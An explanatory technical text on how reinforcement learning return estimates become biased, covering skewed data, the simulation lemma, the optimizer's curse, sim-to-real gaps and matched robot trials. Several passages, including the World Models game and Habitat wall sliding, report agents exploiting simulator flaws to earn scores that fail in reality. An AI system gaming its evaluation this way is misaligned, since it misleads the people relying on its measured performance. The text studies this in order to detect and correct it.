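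More hours of careful driving would have added almost no examples of recovering from errors, so Pomerleau used geometry to create them. From each recorded image, software computed 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model supplied the correct turn for each one. The network then drove at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. The computed images added knowledge of how the view changes when the camera moves, which the recordings lacked.

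One ALVINN network learned to steer on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. Because the edges of the road were faint, the network relied on the ditch. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. As long as the van drove in the original direction, the position of the ditch predicted the correct steering perfectly, so no amount of driving that way would have exposed the mistake.

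ALVINN originally learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network failed at sharp curves when those roads were less curved than the test road. Short recordings of real roads were also a problem because they contained few rare events. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) reported that a four-minute training run included few if any passing cars, and that the van could drive erratically when one appeared. He added artificial examples of such events to the real images. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

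### Records of past treatment

Health records also have gaps because doctors avoid treatments they expect to do harm. In *Bias in Reinforcement Learning*, Smith, Khojandi and Vasudevan (2024) reviewed work on treatment policies learned from health records and warned that such policies can perpetuate existing bias in healthcare. They group the remedies under data management, algorithm design, and clinical understanding of the resulting policy. In a related dissertation, *Insights into the Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Smith (2023) learned dosing plans for the blood thinner heparin from specific patient populations to show how the choice of data can bias a policy.

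A very large dataset does not remove bias that is in the reward itself. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose among six drug treatments after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients in a South Korean registry. The reward depended mainly on how disabled each patient was three months later. On this measure, the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the physicians. After Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration, the difference rose to 0.0101, a result that would very rarely occur by chance.

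But patients who arrive severely ill tend to be more disabled three months later whatever treatment they receive, and they also tend to receive more intensive treatment. The reward therefore partly measured how ill patients were on arrival. Rhee trained one model to predict disability and another to predict early deterioration, without using any information about treatment. The disability model explained 70% of the variation in disability. When the reward counted only the difference between actual and predicted outcomes, the advantage fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero. Subtracting the predictions can also remove some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but that is far too little to explain the fall. A standard check for unrecorded causes did not detect this problem because the severity of the illness was in the records.

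Another way to look for this problem is to compare patients of similar severity. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* reports a learned steroid policy's advantage over clinicians in three severity bands. The advantage was 0.09 to 0.10 in every band in one hospital database and 0.11 to 0.12 in another. This consistency makes severity a less likely explanation for the advantage, although patients within a band can still differ considerably.

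In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a policy's return separately for each racial group. The policy recommends how care teams should contact patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The data came from Waymark, the company where the researchers work. An adverse event, such as an acute medical crisis, gives a negative reward and everything else gives zero, so a return closer to zero is better.

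| Group | Patients | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |

The overall estimate of −0.157 is a reasonable fit for only the smallest group. The interval for "Other" lies entirely below those for Black and White patients, although Basu and colleagues describe the estimates as overlapping across groups.

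A group's return may be lower because its members were more ill to begin with, not because the policy serves them worse, so a fair comparison would need the return of existing care for the same people. Adverse events count only if somebody records them, so a group whose members seldom reach a hospital can look healthier than it is. Basu and colleagues also trained a policy on data reweighted to give racial groups more equal influence, and every group's estimated return came out the same to three decimal places. They acknowledge that their own method "cannot repair upstream data bias".

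### How a policy shapes the next dataset

*Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes practical reinforcement learning as a cycle of deployment, data analysis and redeployment. From the second round on, the data partly reflect the policy's own choices, and some errors correct themselves while others persist.

An agent that overestimates an option tends to choose it and collect data that reveal the error, but an agent that underestimates an option avoids it and so collects no such data. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the slip rate at 0.01 when the true rate is 0.05. It takes the ledge and slips about four times in ten runs instead of the expected once, so anyone monitoring it will soon see the mistake. If the estimate is instead 0.05 and the true rate is 0.01, the robot always takes the safe route. Its log then contains no steps on the ledge, so retraining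 leaves the estimate at 0.05.

Basu and colleagues trained their main policy only on patient situations whose predicted risk fell below a threshold, which in one version kept about 88% of them. They suggest that the deployed system could also withhold recommendations above the threshold. This caution is sensible, but the programme would then learn nothing about how its recommendations work for the patients at highest risk. Care teams may also follow the recommendations they receive, and a later analyst could mistake their compliance for independent agreement.

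Danks and London point out that a system for allocating healthcare influences the future population. If it sends fewer nurses to a neighbourhood and health there declines, the next dataset will correctly show a less healthy neighbourhood. An analyst who has no record of where the nurses went will not know why health declined.

One remedy is to set aside a few decisions for testing. If the robot takes the ledge on one run in fifty, chosen at random, it loses less than 1 unit of return per run on average, even if the true slip rate is 0.05. A thousand runs would then include about twenty along the ledge, with about eight slips if the rate is 0.05 and about two if it is 0.01. A hospital would need an approved trial to assign treatments at random.

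### What reweighting and new data can repair

Reweighting fixes the covariate shift in the robot's log. Half the deployment days are wet, so each of the 10 wet runs gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each of the 90 dry runs gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The expected average falls from 52.0 to the correct 13.0. The typical error rises from about 6 to about 15 because the ten wet runs now carry half the weight, but the estimate is still accurate enough to reject the ledge as an everyday route. Importance weighting applies the same idea to differences between policies.

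A larger log with the same mix of weather helps only if the engineer reweights the runs, because the reweighting can then draw on more wet runs. To reweight, the engineer must know the weather on each run and have recorded some runs in each kind of weather. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators could classify the weather in 4,077 photographs, of which 277 showed rain. The detectors missed 17.9% of adults in dry weather and 29.1% in rain, so an engineer could estimate the miss rate for a rainier city by weighting the two rates. Fog and snow were too rare to analyse, so including them would require more photographs.

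New data are also the only direct remedy when the environment has changed, as with the resurfaced ledge, and the engineer should then discard the old wet runs instead of giving them more weight. The engineer should collect whatever data the log lacks. Ten more runs along the wet ledge would double the number of such runs in the log, though each would earn about 86 fewer units of return than the safe route. A hundred more runs on dry days would add no information about what happens in the rain.

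Danks and London note that a designer who knows how the data are biased can cancel the bias by building an opposite one into the algorithm. For a detector that misses one child in five, this could mean multiplying the number of recorded close passes by 1.25. The engineer cannot learn that figure from the detector's log, however long it grows, because the missed children are not in it. Someone has to stand by the path and count them, or fit the robot with a second kind of sensor.

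## How model error becomes an inflated return estimate

A rough measure of a model's error is enough to calculate how wrong its return estimate could be. For a policy fixed in advance, the estimate may be too high or too low. When an algorithm uses the same model to choose the policy, the estimate is much more likely to be too high, because the algorithm favours policies whose returns the model overestimates.

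### The simulation lemma

The standard result for a fixed policy is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits the error in a policy's value, given the largest error the model makes in any single step. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The model's expected rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_T$ in *L1 distance*, which adds up the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state. On the ledge, for example, the real chances of a safe step and a slip are 0.95 and 0.05, and the simulator has 0.99 and 0.01. The L1 distance is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$, although only 0.04 of the probability is in the wrong place. The lemma is

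$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V_\pi$ is the true value and $\hat V_\pi$ the model's.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof, which follows the policy for one step. Let $D$ be the largest value error at any state. In that step the model can get the reward wrong by $\epsilon_R$. It can also put $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. The best and worst states differ in value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the misplaced probability changes the value by at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$ after discounting. The errors from the next state onwards add at most $\gamma D$. Therefore

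$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

At a discount of 0.99, the lemma multiplies a reward error by 100 and a transition error by 4,950, because a wrong reward affects only one step while a wrong state affects every step after it. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly splits the error at each step into *response error*, which is the simulator's mistake about the situations the real system is in at that step, and *state-displacement error*, which arises because the simulated system has by then drifted into different situations. On the ledge, 91% of simulated robots reach the tenth step, but only 63% of real ones do.

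The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Its square appears in the lemma partly because the maximum return also grows with the horizon. As a share of the maximum return, the bound on transition error grows only linearly with the horizon. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, considers linear growth the best achievable in general.

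### The tight bound

With a discount of 0.99, no reward error and a transition error of 0.02, which means the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the lemma allows a value error of 99. The maximum value is 100, so the bound rules out almost no errors.

Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overcounts the model's error. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, the proof adds this up to 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200 steps. But each step can add new error only from simulated runs that haven't already gone wrong.

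Their proof instead tracks how much probability the real and modelled processes still share. The *overlap* of two distributions is the smaller of their two probabilities for each state, summed over all states. For the ledge's slip rates, the overlap is $0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96$. Overlap equals one minus half the L1 distance, so from any state the real and modelled next-state distributions overlap by at least $1 - \epsilon_T/2$.

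Both processes start in the same state, so the overlap between their state distributions begins at 1. At each step, at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the shared probability remains shared. Some of the probability that is not shared may overlap again later, which can only increase the total. The overlap after $t$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$.

Where the processes overlap, their expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. Elsewhere they differ by at most 1, since all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The difference in reward at step $t$ is therefore at most

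$$1 - (1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$$

Discounting and summing over all steps gives

$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\tilde\gamma}$$

where $\tilde\gamma = (1-\epsilon_T/2)\,\gamma$ is the discount factor reduced by the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step.

For the same numbers, the new bound is $100 - 1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 49.7$, half the old one. The two nearly agree when the model is very accurate and separate quickly as it gets worse:

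| Transition error (L1) | Probability misplaced per step | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.04 | 2% | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The bound cannot be tightened without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. The example has two states. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives 0, and in reality the process never leaves the state it starts in. The model reduces the first state's reward to $1-\epsilon_R$ and adds a chance $\epsilon_T/2$ per step of falling into the second. With the numbers above, the true value of the first state is 100. In the model, the process stays in the first state with probability 0.99 at each step and the discount is also 0.99, so the value is about 50.3, the same as if the process never left and the discount were 0.9801.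 The model's estimate is too low here, but if the model and reality are swapped, it is too high by the same amount.

In the ledge example, the simulated and real outcome probabilities overlap by 0.96 at each step, so the simulated and real distributions over ten-step trajectories overlap by at least $0.96^{10}$, or 66.5%. Returns range from −120 to 80, so the return bias can be at most $0.335 \times 200 \approx 67$. The actual bias is 58, which is close to this bound because every simulator error shifts the return in the same direction and a slip is nearly the worst possible outcome.

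### What a worst-case bound leaves out

Suppose the two slip rates were swapped, so that the simulator had 0.05 and the real ledge 0.01. The L1 distance would still be 0.08 and the bound would still be 67, but the forecast for the ledge would now be 58 too low. A bound on the size of an error doesn't indicate whether the forecast is too high or too low.

Nor does it distinguish between policies. The lemma uses the model's largest error anywhere, so the bound is the same for the safe route, whose return the simulator predicts perfectly. Jiang gives the exact expression from which the lemma follows. When the rewards are known, and if one keeps the sign, it is

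$$\hat J(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat V_\pi(s')\right]$$

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real environment, with later ones counting for less. The bracket is positive when the model moves probability from bad outcomes to good ones, negative when it does the opposite, and zero when it confuses outcomes of equal value.

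The calculation for the ledge needs no discount factor. A real robot takes 8.03 steps there on average, and at each step the simulator underestimates the probability of slipping by 0.04. In the simulator, surviving a step is worth between 165 and 200 more than slipping, depending on how much of the ledge is left, with an average of 181. The bias is therefore $8.03 \times 0.04 \times 181 \approx 58$. An engineer can't evaluate this expression without knowing the real probabilities, but it shows that they are most worth measuring in places the policy visits often and where the outcomes differ greatly in value.

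The model's largest error is also very hard to measure. To guarantee that the return estimate is off by less than 5 at a discount of 0.99, the model may misplace no more than about one transition in 1,900 for every action in every state. With the 200 test steps on the ledge, we could only estimate that the slip rate was between about 0.02 and 0.08. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the same objection in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and give a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the recorded data.

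The average is easier to estimate, but the bound then needs a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that recorded the data. At a discount of 0.99, this term is large even when the two policies differ only slightly. Suppose the operators turned left half the time at some junction, and the new policy does so 50.3% of the time. The second term alone is then about 120, more than the maximum value of 100. It would be just as large if the model were perfect and the actual error were zero.

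The lemma is also poorly suited to many neural-network models. Engineers often train such a model to predict a single next position by reducing the distance between the predicted and actual positions. If it predicts 2.01 metres and the robot stops at 2.00, the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible, because the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap. Jiang suggests that these models can work when value changes smoothly with position, so that a centimetre hardly matters. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for environments without randomness. The bound requires small differences in position to grow more slowly from step to step than discounting shrinks their effect. Smoothness can fail at the edge of a ledge, where a centimetre can determine whether the robot slips.

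### Choosing the policy with the best estimate

Engineers usually want to find a good policy, not just evaluate one. Lobel and Parr show that choosing the policy that is best in the model, instead of the one that is actually best, loses at most twice the value error in return, because the loss depends on the difference between the two policies' biases. In the example above, this bound allows a loss of more than 99 out of 100, so it is almost useless. But choosing a policy this way has a more predictable effect on the return estimate.

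Suppose the engineer simulates several policies and keeps the one with the highest average return. Each estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ contains noise, from a limited number of runs or from the data that went into the model. Jensen's inequality states that $\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X])$ for any convex function $f$, that is, any function whose value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. The maximum of several numbers is such a function, so

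$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\right] \ge \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J(\pi)\right]$$

One can check this without the theorem. In any round of simulations, the highest score is at least as high as the safe route's score, so the average highest score over many rounds is at least the safe route's average. The same is true of every other policy. The average highest score equals the best policy's average only if one policy scores highest, or ties for highest, in every round.

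Suppose ten policies are each worth 50, and their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 10, about what 31 runs on the simulated ledge would give. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the policy with the highest estimate looks worth about 65 but earns 50 in deployment. With 100 policies, the highest estimate would be about 75, and with 1,000, about 82.

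Decision analysts usually call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the effect for cost minimization, where the option with the lowest estimated cost tends to cost more than estimated, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

The size of the effect depends on how much the policies' true returns differ, as well as on the noise. If one of the ten had a true return of 80 and the rest had 50, it would win about 90% of the time, and the winner's estimate would exceed its true return by about 3.5 on average instead of 15. Errors shared across policies also inflate the winner's estimate less than separate errors do. If the engineer tests every policy on the same simulated days, a lucky run of dry weather can raise all the scores without changing their order. With a correlation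 of 0.75 between the errors, the winner in the original example would have an estimated return of about 58 instead of 65.

The engineer can remove this part of the bias by simulating the winner again with new random numbers. The new estimate averages 50 because the engineer did not use it to choose the winner. Any error in the simulator itself remains.

### Simulation optimisation bias

The noise can also come from the simulators themselves. An engineer who is unsure about friction or weather can choose a distribution of environment parameters, draw $n$ simulators from it, and look for the policy with the highest average return $\hat J_n$ over all of them. For this setting, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *simulation optimisation bias* as

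$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ stands for one simulator's parameters and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return there. It is the expected best score on the sampled simulators minus the best average that any policy could achieve over the whole distribution. By Jensen's inequality it is never negative.

In the example of the ledge with changing weather, the ledge returns 61.8 on dry days and −35.7 on wet ones. It averages 13.0 over an equal mix of the two, so the safe route, which returns 50, is the better choice overall. Suppose the engineer trains on $n$ simulated days drawn at random. If the sample is a single dry day, the ledge looks best.

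| Simulated days | Chance of choosing the ledge | Simulation optimisation bias | Forecast minus true return of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.4 |

Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never increases as the sample grows. Leaving out each of $n+1$ simulated days in turn gives $n+1$ smaller samples of $n$ days. A policy's average score over all the days equals the average of its scores on these smaller samples. The best score a single policy can reach over all the days therefore can't exceed the average of the best scores reached when a policy is chosen separately for each smaller sample.

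The last column of the table is much larger than the simulation optimisation bias because it compares the forecast with the return of the policy the operator will deploy, which may be worse than the best possible policy used to calculate the bias. With one simulated day, the robot takes the ledge half the time and then earns 37 less than it would on the safe route, an average loss of 18.5. Adding this to the bias of 5.9 gives the operator's average disappointment of 24.4.

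The same distinction applies to the paper's example of a person about to be shot upwards by a catapult on either Mars or Venus. Without knowing which planet they are on, the person must choose how far to stretch the spring so that the average flight is as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the simulation optimisation bias was about 0.91 metres. Muratore and colleagues describe this as how much higher the shot will go in reality, but it is the gap between the forecast height and the average height at the best possible setting. At the chosen setting, the shot should therefore exceed the forecast by at least that much on average.

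All of this assumes that the deployment environment comes from the same distribution as the simulators. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine, and SPOTA, their algorithm for limiting the bias, depends on it. Without the assumption, the forecast contains a second error:

$$\underbrace{\hat J_n(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{from choosing on a finite sample}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{from the wrong distribution}}$$

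Here $\hat\pi$ is the chosen policy and $J_{\text{sim}}$ is its average return over the full distribution of simulators. The sampling error is zero or positive on average. The modelling error can have either sign, and drawing more simulators does not reduce it.

If 70% of real days are wet instead of half, the ledge's true average is −6.5, and an engineer who trained on one simulated day would overestimate the return by 34.1 on average instead of 24.4. If only 30% are wet, the overestimate falls to 14.6. A large enough error in the other direction can turn the overestimate into an underestimate. For example, if the real weather matches the simulator but the simulator deducts a fee of 30 per run that no longer exists, the choice of route stays the same and the forecast is 5.6 too low on average.

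Modelling error can also come from physical effects that none of the sampled simulators include. Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real balancing machines, and every policy had a larger gap between simulation and reality on the one that balances a pole on a moving cart. They suspected that the cause was effects missing from their simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

### Model exploitation

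An algorithm can also inflate the estimate when there is no sampling noise at all. Suppose the engineer can calculate every policy's return in the model exactly. For each policy,

$$\hat J(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + B(\pi)$$

where $B$ is the return bias. An algorithm that searches for a high $\hat J$ can find it through good behaviour or through a large bias, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two. *RENEW* (2026) uses the term *model exploitation* for a policy that earns artificially high returns from transitions the model gets wrong. The wall sliding in the Habitat simulator made the same thing possible in a hand-built environment.

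*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that learned to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. In some runs, the agent moved in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. In others, its movements made the fireballs disappear. Neither trick worked in the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that in one form of the learned environment, a policy reached the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time but did worse than random play in the real game.

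Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the policy usually fails because it visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. A model can therefore predict the recorded runs very accurately and still be badly wrong about the resulting policy's return. That accuracy was measured before the policy search began, and the search then moves towards policies whose return the model overestimates.

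*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The ledge simulator meets this definition because the ledge's return is 11.8 higher than the safe route's in the simulator but 46.3 lower in reality. The paper proves that this kind of reversal is almost unavoidable if the set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same return. In all other cases, some small adjustment to a policy raises the return in one and lowers it in the other.

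An exploitable model can still lead to the best policy, because the two policies it ranks in the wrong order need not include the best one. Suppose the simulator's slip rate is 0.01 and the real one is 0.015, so that the ledge is the better route in both. A robot that takes the ledge on 82% of days and otherwise stays in the depot, earning nothing, averages 50.6 in the simulator, just above the safe route, but 43.7 in reality, below the safe route. The model is therefore exploitable by the definition, yet an engineer who trains in it and deploys the best policy loses nothing.

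The paper also defines a tolerance $\varepsilon$ to leave out unimportant reversals, counting only cases where the model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$. It uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate the longest horizon at which no such case can occur. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step and the engineer tolerates reversals of up to 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A rougher estimate is the square root of the ratio of the tolerance to the misplaced probability, here $\sqrt{1/0.01} = 10$.

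These figures agree with common practice. Luo, Xu and colleagues report that some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model because errors build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a robot-control method that plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Over 30 test runs of one task, swinging a jointed pendulum upright, its predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and suggests that constant replanning may also help. One task is limited evidence, but it shows that optimising in a learned model need not produce a large bias.

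The delivery robot's safe route takes 25 steps, so a ten-step plan can't reach the reward at the bay. The robot needs an estimate of the reward it would collect after the plan ends. A learned value function can supply one, but it has its own errors.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned models for robots, still names exploitation as the way training inside such models fails. Some recent methods filter the simulated experience before the policy learns from it, but the survey notes that a strict filter discards useful experience and a loose one lets in states the model can't predict. Lobel and Parr have shown that the general bound cannot be tightened, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from how engineers train the model.

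### Overestimation in learned value functions

An agent can overestimate its return without any model of the environment. In *Q-learning*, a widely used method, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. The maximum selects from noisy estimates, so Jensen's inequality applies again.

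Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states. From state A, going right ends the run with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to state B, which offers many actions, each with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going right is therefore better. Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each one once. The highest of its ten estimates is about $-0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44$ on average, so the agent goes left. After 100 tries of each action, the highest estimate still averages about 0.05. It takes about 240 tries of each action for the average overestimate to drop below 0.1, at which point B starts to look worse than going right.

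The error then spreads backwards through the states, because each state's estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. If taking the maximum adds 0.5 at every state and the discount is 0.99, the overestimate can reach $0.99 \times 0.5/(1-0.99) = 49.5$. This is the same recursion as in the simulation lemma, except that all the errors are now positive.

Combining a learned value function with a learned model adds another source of error. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies Dyna, a family of methods in which the agent updates its values using both real steps and steps simulated by a model. If the model predicts a state that cannot exist, the agent still assigns it a value. That value is essentially arbitrary because no real experience has corrected it, and the paper calls it *hallucinated*.

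One example is BorderWorld, a grid with a goal and a border that the agent can't enter. A neural network learns that moving west reduces the agent's horizontal position by one, which is true almost everywhere. When the agent is next to the border, the network wrongly predicts that it will step inside. Suppose the values of unvisited states start at 1, the discount is 0.9, and the goal, which gives a reward of 1, is ten steps away. Heading for the goal is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, but stepping into the border appears to be worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the agent tries to enter the border. Because the agent never gets inside, it can't learn what being there is worth.

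In a world this simple, the agent may eventually correct the model because it keeps going to the place where the prediction fails. Aminmansour and colleagues consider this correction unrealistic in larger environments, and they found that the harm persisted in several standard test problems.

One remedy is to run the model backwards. The agent starts from a state it has visited, predicts which states and actions could have led there, and updates their estimated values towards the visited state's value. The model may predict an impossible earlier state, but the agent no longer uses that state's value as a target for real ones. In BorderWorld, this method kept working with an imperfect model when earlier versions of Dyna failed, and the same pattern appeared in three standard problems. The method does not remove the overestimate that Q-learning produces by itself, because each update still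 uses the highest estimated action value in the visited state.

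## Measuring the gap with matched trials

The most direct way to check a forecast is to run the same policy in the simulator and on the real robot, from the same starting points, and compare the scores. This measures the combined effect of every mismatch, including those nobody thought to list, as well as any loss from model exploitation. But real runs are slow and expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of real runs in robotics studies at 20 to 40, which is too few to measure a small gap.

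### The procedure

The engineer first chooses a metric, which must be the same in simulation and deployment. For the delivery robot, success might mean reaching the bay within two minutes without touching anyone. If the simulator ignores light contact but staff count it as a failure, part of the difference in scores will come from the mismatched definitions of success.

The engineer then copies the test course into the simulator, with the same obstacles, starting points and goals. These should be a random sample of what the robot will meet in deployment, because a gap measured on an easy course applies only to easy courses. The engineer runs several policies on the course in both environments, a few times from each starting point.

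For each policy, let $D_j$ be the simulated score minus the real score in matched run $j$. The sim-to-real gap is the average of the $D_j$. With $n$ independent runs, its 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the $D_j$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Matching largely cancels the effect of route difficulty, because a hard route is usually hard in both environments, but it doesn't cancel the effect of chance events such as a slip.

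On the ledge, 20 real runs would give an average return near 3.7, with an interval of about 44 either side. The simulated average of 61.8 is almost exact because the simulator can do many more runs. The measured gap would therefore be about 58, with an interval from 14 to 102. This is very rough, but it shows that the forecast is too high. The upper limit for the ledge's real return is about 48, just below the safe route's 50.

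The correlation across policies measures how well the simulator predicts which policies will do better. If policy $i$ has average scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all the policies, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

If three policies have success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in simulation and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in reality, the correlation is exactly 1, but every simulated rate is 0.3 too high. An engineer could safely use this simulator to choose a policy, but not to promise a customer a success rate. A simulator can also predict success rates closely but rank the policies wrongly. If the simulated rates are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 and the real ones are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, the average gap is zero and no simulated rate is off by more than 0.04, but the correlation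 is −1 because the simulator ranks the policies in reverse.

The correlation also depends on which policies the engineer includes. With only two policies, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless they tie, so the delivery robot's two routes can't give a useful correlation. A set that ranges from very poor to excellent tends to give a high correlation even if the simulator can't distinguish between the best few.

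### Wall sliding in Habitat

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) proposed this correlation as a way to judge simulators and called it the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. Researchers were then competing in the Habitat Challenge, where agents navigated simulated buildings, but nobody knew whether the winners would also do best on a robot.

The real robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, drove in a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres. Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles there in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They had trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in scans of other buildings, varying the sensors and simulator settings. Each policy drove five routes in each layout, three times in simulation and three times in reality, for 810 runs in all. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

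A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 steps. The study also used *success weighted by path length* (SPL), which gives a successful run less credit the more its path exceeds the shortest one.

With the contest's settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success. For SPL it was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies came out in the opposite order in reality.

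One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When an agent drove into a wall at an angle, the simulator let it slide along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. Habitat then measured each step as a straight line from start to end, and that line could cut through the wall. The agents learned to use this, taking shortcuts that looked better than the best possible path.

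The individual scores in the study fit this explanation. With the contest's settings, the nine policies averaged an SPL of 0.67 in the simulated room and 0.57 in the real one. The simulator overestimated SPL by about 0.16 for the three policies trained with sliding and 0.08 for the other six. Training also differed in how much random error the simulator added to movements, so sliding may not explain the whole difference. Sliding had a larger effect in scans of furnished buildings, where turning it off cut the three policies' average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34.

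Kadian and colleagues then looked for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of movement error. Turning off both sliding and movement error worked best, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL. The number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. The average simulated SPL also dropped to 0.52, so forecasts that had been 0.10 too high became about 0.05 too low. The search did not select for this change, because a constant error does not affect the correlation.

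The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies they used to report the result. The best of 22 combinations benefits from luck, just as the best of 22 policies does. Nine policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.18 and from 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844, and neither interval accounts for the search over settings.

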